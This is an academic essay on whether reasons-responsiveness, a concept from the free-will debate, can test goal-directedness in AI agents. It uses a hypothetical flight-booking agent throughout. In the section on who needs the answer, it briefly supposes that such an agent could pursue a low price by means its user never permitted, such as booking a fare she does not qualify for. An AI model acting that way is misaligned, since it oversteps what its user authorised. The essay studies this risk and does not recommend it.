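# Reasons-responsiveness as a test of goal-directedness in AI systems

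## Why theories of free will are proposed as tests of agency in AI

A decision process is reasons-responsive if it would produce different actions given sufficient reason to act differently. Philosophers developed the idea in the debate about free will, where it helps determine when a person controls her actions. Some philosophers and AI researchers now apply it to software. It might also help show whether an AI system is goal-directed, meaning that it steers towards some outcome across varied circumstances, changing its behaviour when the route to that outcome changes.

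Suppose a user asks a booking agent, a program that can search travel sites and pay for tickets, for the cheapest flight from Vienna to Lisbon on Friday. The agent opens a page of results and buys the cheapest ticket, for €89. It may have been pursuing the goal of a low price. Or it may only have produced a trained output, clicking the top row because the pages it met in training nearly always listed the cheapest flight first and clicking there nearly always earned a good score.

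The purchase fits both descriptions, but the two kinds of agent would behave differently on other pages. If the site had listed flights by departure time, with the €89 fare in the sixth row, an agent seeking a low price would buy from the sixth row, while an agent with the top-row habit would buy whichever flight left first. If the €89 fare stayed on top but carried a compulsory €40 baggage charge, and the next fare was €99 with no extras, only the price-seeking agent would switch. If only the site's background colour changed, that agent would have no reason to switch and should buy the same ticket as before.

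Training can produce an agent that buys a ticket by comparing prices or one that buys it by clicking on the top row. Because both agents learned their behaviour through training, calling a purchase "only a trained output" does not establish which of these processes led to it.

### Determinism and compatibilism

Philosophers of free will have long asked what an action depends on, largely because they worry about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the view that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go from then on. This differs from fatalism, the view that an event will happen whatever anyone does, because under determinism what people do is often among the causes. Determinism also does not imply predictability, since a deterministic system can be so sensitive to small disturbances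 that nobody could forecast it.

Determinism seems to threaten free will in two ways. If the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, nobody could ever have done otherwise. And if the causes of every action reach back to before the agent's birth, nobody is the ultimate source of what she does. Compatibilism is the thesis that free will is still compatible with determinism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

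Early compatibilists such as Hobbes took freedom to be the ability to do what one wants without obstruction. Their successors added that a person "could have done otherwise" if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contains a counterexample that most philosophers regard as decisive. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a black puppy and a blond one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted it, but she could not have wanted it, so she could not have chosen it. The analysis wrongly implies that she could have, because it considers a situation in which the condition doesn't limit her. Anyone testing a machine can make the same mistake, since we learn little about the booking agent as it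 is from the fact that it would have bought another ticket after different training.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the assumption that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Jones decides to shoot Smith and does so. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black was ready to force him to shoot if he wavered, but Jones never wavered, so Black never stepped in. Jones could not have failed to shoot Smith, yet he seems fully responsible. Philosophers still argue about whether the example works, but it led many compatibilists to focus on the process that actually led to the action. Frankfurt's own theory focuses on whether the agent wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, while John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's focuses on whether the process behind the action responds to reasons.

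Conditions of this kind suit machines because they concern how behaviour depends on reasons and desires, and an experimenter can vary both and observe the result. A theory that required uncaused choice would be useless here because it would exclude every ordinary computer program, both the one that compares prices and the one that clicks on the top row. If it counted randomness as freedom, it would admit both as soon as an engineer added a random number generator. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are agents in the sense that matters for responsibility, and List thinks that some AI systems may well have free will, but neither thinks randomness makes an action one's own.

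List also responds to the objection that an AI system is "just" an algorithm. List argues that each cell in a human being is a mindless mechanism, so if mechanical parts ruled out agency, they would rule it out in people too. Predictability doesn't rule out agency either. List dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant, and the order is still a choice even though friends can predict it.

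Borrowing from the free-will debate is risky because a system could fail a condition for free will and still be goal-directed. Compatibilists were writing about people, whose agency was not in doubt, and wanted to know which human actions were free. Someone addicted to a drug may be unfree and still very resourceful at getting it.

### Agents, goals and reasons

In the broadest sense that Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) mention in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, including a thermostat. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) prefer to describe agents by the degree to which they have seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has these capacities only to a low degree, but it differs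 in kind from a speck of dust that drifts along the same path.

A goal here is the outcome a system steers towards. A policy is the rule, stated or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Every agent has a policy, even if it is only "click on the top row", so having a policy is not evidence that an agent has a goal.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She would then do what the normative reason favours,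 but not for that reason. Other reasons only explain why an agent acted. A ticket's position in the top row may explain why the booking agent bought it, even though that position did not count in favour of buying it.

Sceptics about machine agency often rely on this gap. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) *Asymmetric Communication* (2026)

 counts among their grounds the charge that current systems act merely in accordance with reasons and never for them. On the ordinary results page, the top-row habit is a clean case of that.

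An instrumental reason favours an action because the action serves a goal the agent already has. In an example from the encyclopedia, Ronnie wants to dance, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. Similarly, if the booking agent's goal is a low price, the fact that one fare is €10 lower is an instrumental reason to buy it. Such reasons are the easiest to build into a test because nobody has to decide whether the goal is good, though the tester does have to guess the goal before she can say what counts as a reason.

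The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method for making such guesses. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it up. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what serves those desires given those beliefs.

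Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really is a believer. Many readers object that the strategy also works on chess computers and, more modestly, on thermostats. List keeps the method but treats its success as evidence of agency, not as the definition. List also requires the intentional explanation to be clearly better than its rivals. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical description predicts its behaviour just as well. To pass, the booking agent needs a record of choices that are predicted by "it seeks low prices" but not by "it clicks on the top row".

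### How a booking agent works

The core of such an agent is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human writing.

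Training can then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Keshet's account of training leaves this stage out. In that account, sampling starts only after training ends, but in reinforcement learning the algorithm scores outputs that the model has sampled. Reward does not determine which goal the system has, or whether it has one. If a page lists fares in order of price, a system that clicks on the top row earns the same reward as one that compares fares.

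To turn a language model into an agent, developers put it inside a larger program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe such an agent as a language model with added capacities to observe, remember and plan. A booking agent, for example, starts from a prompt that contains the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a flight search and a payment form. The model writes a command, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. This loop runs until the task is over, and a memory file can carry notes from one session to the next. As Chai and Railton point out, the end goal still mostly comes from a human, while the system works out sub-goals and plans.

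### Who needs the answer

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, need to predict behaviour in untested situations. The two booking agents would fail in different ways. The one with the top-row habit wastes money when a site changes its layout. The one that steers towards low prices copes with the new layout, but it may also find ways to save money that its user never meant to allow, such as booking a fare she does not qualify for. Chai and Railton trace a distinctive risk of AI agents to this freedom over means, which also makes them useful, since a driverless taxi would be no good if the passenger had to specify every turn.

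Other people ask whether agency could give an AI system moral status, so that it would matter for its own sake. Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough for this, even without consciousness. They distinguish three levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those attitudes, and a rational agent can also assess whether they are justified and adopt principles. They argue partly that satisfying a desire may benefit someone who never experiences the satisfaction, an idea some philosophers use to explain how the dead can be harmed.

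Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that language agents have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious, though they do not claim that their argument is conclusive. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several more authors who would ground moral standing or personhood in preferences, goals or agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), however, notes that most accounts of moral status require consciousness and that minimal agency does not confer it. A positive result for the booking agent would therefore matter morally only if combined with a disputed ethical premise.

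Courts, companies and users want to know who is responsible for what an AI system does. Keshet argues that responsibility stays with the humans and institutions that design, deploy and use it. Keshet accepts that free will consists of responding to reasons and owning one's actions, but denies that language models do either. Keshet's main reason is that the models select tokens by learned statistics and their outputs, like a thermometer's "22°C", have meaning only for the people who read them.

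The first half of that argument is weak as it stands, because a statistical description of the parts does not rule out a process that responds to reasons at a higher level, just as a description of neurons does not. The second half is harder to answer. No experiment on ticket purchases can settle it, because a system could track prices perfectly while the prices meant nothing to it. But that is an objection to calling the system responsible, and it leaves open whether the system steers towards low prices. List also separates these questions, treating free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought.

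### Behaviour, intervention and internals

The simplest evidence is the agent's behaviour, meaning its record of purchases and what it writes about them. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that current language models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness already, since they could hardly deal with demanding users without tracking what those users want. It also grants that a model can write deep analysis without initiating any action. What an agent writes about value for money is therefore poor evidence of what led to a purchase. A long record of cheap tickets is little better if every page listed the cheapest one first, since the agent may have just picked the top result.

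An intervention changes one feature of a situation from outside and leaves the rest as it was. Moving the €89 fare to the sixth row is an intervention, and it distinguishes between two explanations that a thousand ordinary purchases would not. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), an early study with a similar approach, gave language models moral dilemmas, asked them to explain their decisions, and tested whether new information, such as a personal relationship, changed their judgements. However, it measured only the judgements the models stated, and a system that states good judgements may still act on something other than those judgements.

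The remaining evidence comes from inside the model. Researchers can read the numbers a network computes before it produces its output and look for states that represent features of the world. List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. A similar search in the booking agent might find a state that encodes the total price of each fare. Finding it would not show that the agent uses it, so the researchers would have to change that state without changing the page and see whether the agent buys a different ticket.

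## Choosing which property the test is meant to detect

Pursuing a goal, acting for a reason and being responsible (deserving blame or credit) are three different properties. Suppose researchers change the booking agent's internal record of a price, and the agent then buys a different ticket. One researcher may conclude that the agent pursues low prices, and another that it buys tickets for reasons. A customer who ends up with the wrong ticket may ask whether the agent is to blame. A tester has to choose which property to test for before writing any scenarios, because an agent's reaction to a baggage charge can show which goal it pursues but not whether it deserves blame.

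### Dung's five dimensions of agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* splits agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. One system can then be more of an agent than another on some dimensions and less on others, without any overall ranking.

Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else intervening. A chatbot that waits for a prompt lacks even the minimal form, while a cat, which moves on its own and acquires new preferences over its life, has a lot of it. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between, so a model that only recommends flights has none. Planning is the ability to make decisions that are coherent over time. It requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means treating some outcomes as worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Intentionality, as Dung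 uses the word, is the ability to act for reasons. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that cover much of the same ground, but they count learning separately, where Dung puts it under autonomy, and they reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents.

Autonomy and efficacy matter little to a test of goals. The booking agent does nothing until a user asks for a flight, but it may then pursue a low price persistently. List compares systems like this to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. If a person had to press the final "pay" button, that wouldn't change how the agent chose the ticket.

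For Dung, a system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks some state in many kinds of situations and maintains it when disturbed, so that ascribing the goal helps people predict, understand or control the system. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't seek or maintain any state. More questionably, Dung says that the best way to predict a large language model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Training selected for accuracy, but accuracy would be the model's own goal only if the model also acted to make its predictions accurate, for example by steering a conversation towards sentences that are easy to predict.

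A high level of goal-directedness requires what Dung calls goal-directed control. A system with this control represents how good outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. It uses both to work out the expected value of each action and picks the best. Under habitual control, the system instead learns the value of the actions themselves. A booking agent with a habit has learned that clicking on the top row tends to go well, but it need not represent the low price that made it go well. Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of control in animals by making an outcome less valuable and checking whether the animal still works for it.

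A system with enough habits could look goal-directed on every page a tester shows it. The difference would become visible on a page unlike any in training, where habits give no guidance but a representation of prices still does. Goal-directed control is therefore the more useful property to detect for predicting behaviour in new situations, though it is harder to establish from behaviour alone.

### Butlin on learning to pursue a goal

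The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes a less demanding standard in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when an internal state causes its output and the system learned to produce that output because the state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a neural network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, but Butlin thinks it is a mistake to call AlexNet an agent. It was trained on images paired with correct labels, and its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, so it could not learn to give an answer now for the sake of something later.

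Reinforcement learning makes this possible. In the variant called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the most promising action from the state it has reached, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the booking agent gets 10 points for buying the cheapest fare and nothing for any other step. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm corrects the whole error each time. The agent happens to sort the flights by price and then buys the top one. Buying earns 10 points, so the estimate for buying rises to 10. The next time the agent sorts the list, the error for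 sorting is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The agent comes to value sorting at 9 even though sorting has never earned it a point.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and takes it to be enough for minimal agency. Minimal agency is too weak a target for the test, because the agent in the example has only learned that sorting and clicking lead to good results. If the site changed its "sort" button to order flights by duration, the agent would keep sorting and clicking on the top row until further training lowered its estimates of how well those actions turn out. A test for minimal agency would therefore pass an agent with the kind of habit the tester was trying to rule out.

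### Does searching ahead amount to acting for reasons?

Some reinforcement learners also have a model of their environment, which predicts the state that each action will lead to. They can search forward by trying out actions in the model before taking one. A booking agent of this kind would work out that buying the top ticket means paying €129 with baggage and buying the next one €99, and that €99 is better. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that such systems act for reasons. Given the agent's goal, the €30 saving counts in favour of buying the second ticket. The agent represents that fact and buys the ticket because of it.

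Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, her motor system may predict where various movements would take her hand and select one. She can't reflect on these calculations and doesn't experience them, and we would not normally call them her reasons. So Dung adds two requirements. The system must have beliefs, meaning states that carry information, have some internal structure, change with new evidence, and can combine with one another and with different motivations. It must also own its reasons, for instance if it can represent them as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them.

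Butlin could answer that a motor system is only part of a person, who has her own reasons for reaching, while a forward-searching program may not belong to any larger agent. In that case, only the program's calculations could count as its reasons. But removing a motor system from a person and running it on its own would hardly make it act for reasons. Dung is right that something has to make a consideration the system's own, and forward search doesn't obviously do that.

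Butlin's later work lends Dung some support. Course slides entitled *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a 2024 paper in which Butlin discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman. Radioman has a state that, together with his beliefs, causes him to turn on radios, but he sees no value in having them on. He pursues a goal, perhaps very skilfully, yet it seems odd to say that he has any reason to turn the radios on. One can still say that he has an instrumental reason to press the switch rather than the volume knob, and perhaps Butlin's 2023 argument needs only that.

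The demand for reflection is harder to defend if it is meant to cover every case. Dancy, in *Response to Schwenkler*, points out that someone who has a beer because he is hot and thirsty acts for a reason without any real reasoning. The example doesn't refute Dung, who requires only the ability to reflect, but it does raise the question of why an ability that plays no part in the action should decide whether the agent acted for a reason. The same question arises for animals. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* describes a tradition in which animals act but cannot act for reasons. Hans-Johann Glock has argued that they can, and Maria Alvarez has replied that acting for reasons requires thoughts too complex for them. Martin Niederl takes up the dispute and argues that animals can act for reasons. Dung claims only that beliefs and reflection together are enough for a system to own its reasons,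 and leaves open whether it could come to own them in some simpler way.

*Two kinds of purposive action* calls actions in the middle ground "information-based but unreflective", meaning that they occur because they are in fact reasonable. Forward search fits that description well. A tester could test for this kind of action and add Dung's belief condition, which she can check without asking the system to reflect on anything. For example, if the booking agent has learned that a fare excludes baggage, she could check whether it uses that information only to work out the price or also when the user mentions bringing skis. An agent that uses it in both cases has something closer to a belief than one that only subtracts points from the fare's score.

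Butlin's argument also doesn't carry over automatically to language models. Engineers built forward search into programs such as the Go system AlphaGo, so they know it is there. A language model may write out a comparison of fares before it buys a ticket, but the tester still has to find out whether that comparison, or a similar search inside the network, determines the purchase.

### List's conditions for free will

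On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, none of which requires reflection. It must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker.

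Some compatibilists drop the requirement that an agent have alternative possibilities. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other, and whom we still praise or blame for it. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. Even a deterministic program can meet the requirement. The exact state of the booking agent's hardware may allow only one purchase, but the coarser description "it has seen these fares and can buy any of them" leaves several open, and List holds that choice belongs at this coarser level. List also argues that explaining an action by an agent's goals already assumes that the agent had options. If so, the requirement gives a tester nothing more to measure once she has evidence of intentional agency.

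Causal control is more useful to her. For a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action, List requires two counterfactuals to be true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform the action.

In the booking agent, the relevant state might represent the sixth row as the cheapest. If researchers erase that state, the agent should stop buying from the sixth row, and if they insert it when the agent views similar pages, the agent should start. An agent with the top-row habit might contain the same state and fail both tests, because its behavior doesn't depend on that state.

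The counterfactual about removing the state can miss a state that did cause the behavior. Suppose the program around the model buys the top ticket whenever the model takes more than a minute to reply. If the cheapest fare is at the top of the page, the purchase would go through even without any comparison of prices. When the model does compare prices, the comparison produces the purchase, just as Jones's own decision produced the shooting while Black stood by, but on a strict reading of the counterfactual it makes no difference. The tester can avoid this by switching off the backup rule before she starts.

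Dennett defines agency by success with the intentional stance, while List treats that success only as evidence of agency. This difference affects what a tester may conclude. Suppose "it seeks low prices" predicted every purchase an agent made in a long trial. Dennett would say that the agent had the goal, but List could still change his verdict if researchers examined the agent's internal workings and found a stored list of answers. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) moves between the two positions. It cites the common view that an agent's mental states cause its intentional actions, then counts AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their behaviour as if they had such states.

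The choice of property also explains why Dung and List seem to disagree about chess computers. Dung counts a chess engine as minimally goal-directed. List would not ascribe free will to a chess computer, since it can be described equally well as a function from board positions to moves. Both can be right, because a system may seek checkmate in a wide range of positions without meeting List's stricter standard for free will.

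### Do language models have beliefs, desires and intentions?

List's idea of intentional agency presupposes beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) divides the question of whether language models have them into whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. They take five conditions from philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each one: internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise through selection. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a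 network's internal activity, to guess whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers had also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it played equally well in those, which it could not have done by memorising games.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. On the view they borrow from Robert Stalnaker, someone who desires a thing tends to do whatever would achieve it if her beliefs were correct. Coding agents seem to fit this view, since they break a task into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the goals come from the user's prompt, that each session starts without memories of the last, and that training may have left only a patchwork of competing tendencies. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because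 a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They conclude that the question remains open.

These doubts don't all count equally against goal pursuit. A travel agent gets her goal from her customer and still pursues it. A goal need only last as long as the task, and some AI agents already use memory files to carry notes between sessions. Instability is a more serious objection. If the booking agent bought the €89 ticket when asked for the "cheapest" flight but a €140 one when asked for the "lowest fare", it would not be pursuing a low price.

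Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs. The first reply is easy to accommodate, because a tester can study one session at a time. The second needs tighter limits, because almost any polite answer would fit it. To test it, the tester would need a case where pleasing the user and carrying out the request would lead to different answers, such as when a user asks for the cheapest flight but has mentioned how much she loves a more expensive airline.

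### What responsibility adds

An agent could pass all of these tests and still not be responsible for anything, since it might have no capacity for moral thought. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Fischer and Ravizza's notion of guidance control to AI. It requires a system to recognise morally relevant features of a situation, react to moral reasons, respond differently when those reasons change, and keep its values coherent, all through its own mechanisms. But the paper also holds that a system could fit the functional description of reasons-responsiveness without actually being reasons-responsive, if its responsiveness consisted entirely in optimising a fixed reward signal. This is in tension with the paper's claim that functional organisation constitutes reasons-responsiveness, and it would mean that a tester could not distinguish the two cases by observing behaviour.

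Keshet sets a still stricter standard, requiring commitments, intrinsic meaning and actions that the system attributes to itself. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) also makes commitment to norms the condition for accountability, but argues that experiments can establish whether a system has that commitment. These requirements don't bear on whether the booking agent wants a low price, so a tester who only wants to know that can leave out moral reasons.

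| Target | Conditions needed | Conditions that can be dropped | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | Behaviour changes with instrumental reasons across varied circumstances | Endorsing one's desires, reflecting on reasons, responding to moral reasons | Whether habits that cover many situations are enough, or only goal-directed control |
| Acting for reasons | The system represents a consideration in favour of the action, and that representation makes the difference to what it does | Responding to moral reasons | Whether the system must also have beliefs and own its reasons, as Dung holds, or whether forward search is enough, as Butlin holds |
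| Being responsible | The system responds to moral reasons through a mechanism of its own | Uncaused choice | Alternative possibilities, which List requires and Frankfurt does not; endorsement, which is central for Frankfurt; commitments, which Keshet and Fleig-Goldstein require |

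## What reasons-responsiveness requires of an agent

Fischer and Ravizza give the best-known account of what it takes to respond to reasons. They wanted to know when people are morally responsible for their actions, so some of their conditions have little to do with pursuing a goal. But their theory already provides part of a test, which is to keep the process that produced an action fixed, change the reasons, and see whether the action changes.

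### From alternatives to the process behind the action

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) tell a variant of Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black. Sam plans to murder the mayor because he dislikes the mayor's tax policy. His friend Jack approves but worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he secretly installs a device in Sam's brain. If Sam shows any sign of wavering, Jack will use the device to stimulate Sam's brain and make him decide to kill the mayor. Sam never wavers. He deliberates coolly and shoots the mayor, and the device only monitors him.

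Like Jones, Sam could not have done otherwise but still seems blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by pointing out that the brain stimulation, which would have undermined Sam's responsibility, never happened. Sam's own deliberation produced the shot, so we should judge that deliberation.

In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses a driving example to separate two kinds of control. A driver turns the wheel and her car goes right. She has guidance control because she steers the car to the right, and if she could also have steered it left, she has regulative control too. Now suppose the steering is broken so that the car would go right whichever way she turned the wheel. She doesn't know this, she wants to go right, and the car follows the wheel as usual. She has lost regulative control but still has guidance control, which she would not have if a sneeze had jerked her arm. Fischer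 thinks that responsibility requires only guidance control.

Critics reply that the driver could at least have tried to turn left. Jack's device is supposed to remove even that option, but Sam might still have blushed or shown some other involuntary sign that would have triggered the device. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) answers that such an alternative is too slight to matter. If someone without alternatives were not responsible for what he did, he would not become responsible just because he might have blushed.

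A harder objection concerns how Jack knows when to step in. If the sign he watches for guarantees what Sam will decide, then something has already determined Sam's decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Sam is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee Sam's decision, he could still decide to spare the mayor before Jack can act. Fischer responds that Frankfurt cases can't settle the matter alone and must be combined with other arguments that determinism doesn't rule out responsibility.

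Software testers don't need to take a side in this dispute. They need only the philosophers' point that an override that wasn't triggered, such as the backup rule for slow replies, doesn't change how the model reached its choice.

### Strong and weak reasons-responsiveness

Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean, roughly, the way an action comes about, and he doesn't assume that it is a separate part of the agent. Sam's mechanism was ordinary practical reasoning. If Jack had stepped in, the mechanism would have been direct stimulation of Sam's brain. Given a good reason to spare the mayor, Sam would still have fired, because of Jack. But if we hold fixed that Sam acts from his own reasoning, he might have put the gun away on hearing that the mayor had dropped the tax.

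Holding the mechanism fixed also avoids the older analysis's mistake about Danielle, who could not want to touch a blond dog. We may vary the dogs she is offered, but not her condition.

Fischer and Ravizza define two ways in which a mechanism of some kind, K, can respond to reasons:

- **Strong reasons-responsiveness:** if K operated and there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose to do otherwise and do otherwise.
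- **Weak reasons-responsiveness:** there is at least one possible scenario, with the same laws of nature, in which K operates, the agent has reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.

In 1992, Fischer and Ravizza required only weak reasons-responsiveness for responsibility, but they added that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it depends on what the agent does. In their example, Joan can't stop a missile that someone else has launched at Washington, but she can deflect it to a less populous part of the city. She reasons well and is responsible for deflecting the missile, but not for the fact that Washington is bombed, because it would have been bombed whatever she did. Similarly, if every ticket on a page cost €89, we could learn nothing about a booking agent from its low bill.

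By the time of their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza thought that the strong version demanded too much and the weak version too little. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates both problems with a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but gives in. His mechanism isn't strongly responsive, since he sees a sufficient reason and fails to act on it, yet weakness of will hardly excuses him. In a variant of the case, he would refrain from stealing in only one possible scenario, in which a teenager at the café next door is reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*, and the shoplifter takes this as a reason not to steal. That one scenario makes his mechanism weakly responsive, but it seems a poor ground for holding him responsible.

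Adding more scenarios of this kind doesn't help. The philosopher Michael McKenna imagines a woman whose willingness to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song, or smells of garlic. She responds to more things than the shoplifter does, but her pattern of responses is just as perverse. A tester who only counted how often the booking agent changed its purchase could mistake a similar pattern for reasons-responsiveness.

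### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza split responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out the resulting theory in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately reasons-responsive. Ownership is a separate condition about how she sees herself. A mechanism is moderately responsive if it is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.

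Regular receptivity requires an understandable pattern in the reasons an agent recognises. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. You would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. You are receptive to at least one reason, but unless something explained the difference, we would doubt that you grasped why $5 million was too much. A regularly receptive agent sees that if one price is too high, a higher price is too.

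Fischer and Ravizza test whether a pattern is understandable by imagining an interviewer who asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations. The interviewer takes the agent's values, preferences and beliefs into account, so a pattern that looks odd may turn out to make sense. A traveller might refuse a €40 baggage charge but accept a €60 one because the higher charge covers her skis. The pattern must also be minimally grounded in reality, so someone with a consistent set of delusions would not pass.

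*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives some reason to doubt that an interview is enough. It cites an experiment in which Peterson and Bowler asked participants what would have happened if some event had not occurred. Participants also took a false-belief task, in which they had to work out where a character would look for an object that had been moved in her absence. Among those who answered the what-if questions correctly, 44% of the autistic participants passed the false-belief task, compared with 76% of the control group. When later researchers stated the character's false belief outright, autistic children did better. The paper concludes that autistic people may have difficulty representing possibilities that nobody has described to them, and that some of them might therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for certain actions.

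That conclusion is contestable, but the experiments expose a weakness in the interview. The interviewer describes each hypothetical situation, so the agent never has to think of it unprompted. A booking agent might answer correctly when a user asks whether a baggage charge would make a fare a bad deal, but never look for such charges when it shops.

The standard for reactivity is much lower. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. This asymmetry gives the right result in both shoplifter cases. The weak-willed shoplifter is responsible because he regularly recognises reasons not to steal and would act on some of them. The shoplifter who would be stopped only by a teenager with a particular novel is not responsible, because he doesn't recognise reasons in any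 intelligible pattern.

### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism needs to react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible scenario, because reactivity is "all of a piece". If it can react to one such reason, it can react to all of them, including the one the agent actually faced. They don't say the same of receptivity, because someone can understand one reason and miss another. Fischer adds that an agent who can react to a reason may still find it very hard to do so.

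Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's many attempts to persuade him. He stays home on the day of his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going out, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. He therefore meets the condition for reactivity, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding when it would take a fire to get him out.

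Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. By "responsible" they mean that he is an appropriate target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and whether anyone should actually resent him is a further question. They also insist that Fred differs from someone with a truly irresistible urge, or someone whose brain another person controls like a marionette, because his fear, though very strong, can be overcome.

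The reply identifies a real difference, but the fact that Fred would flee a fire is weak evidence that he could have left home for his daughter's wedding. The two situations might also involve different mechanisms, since panic at the sight of flames could be a different process from the one that keeps him at home. Fischer and Ravizza concede in *The Inevitable* that they have no explicit criterion for when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and they rely on our intuitions about clear cases.

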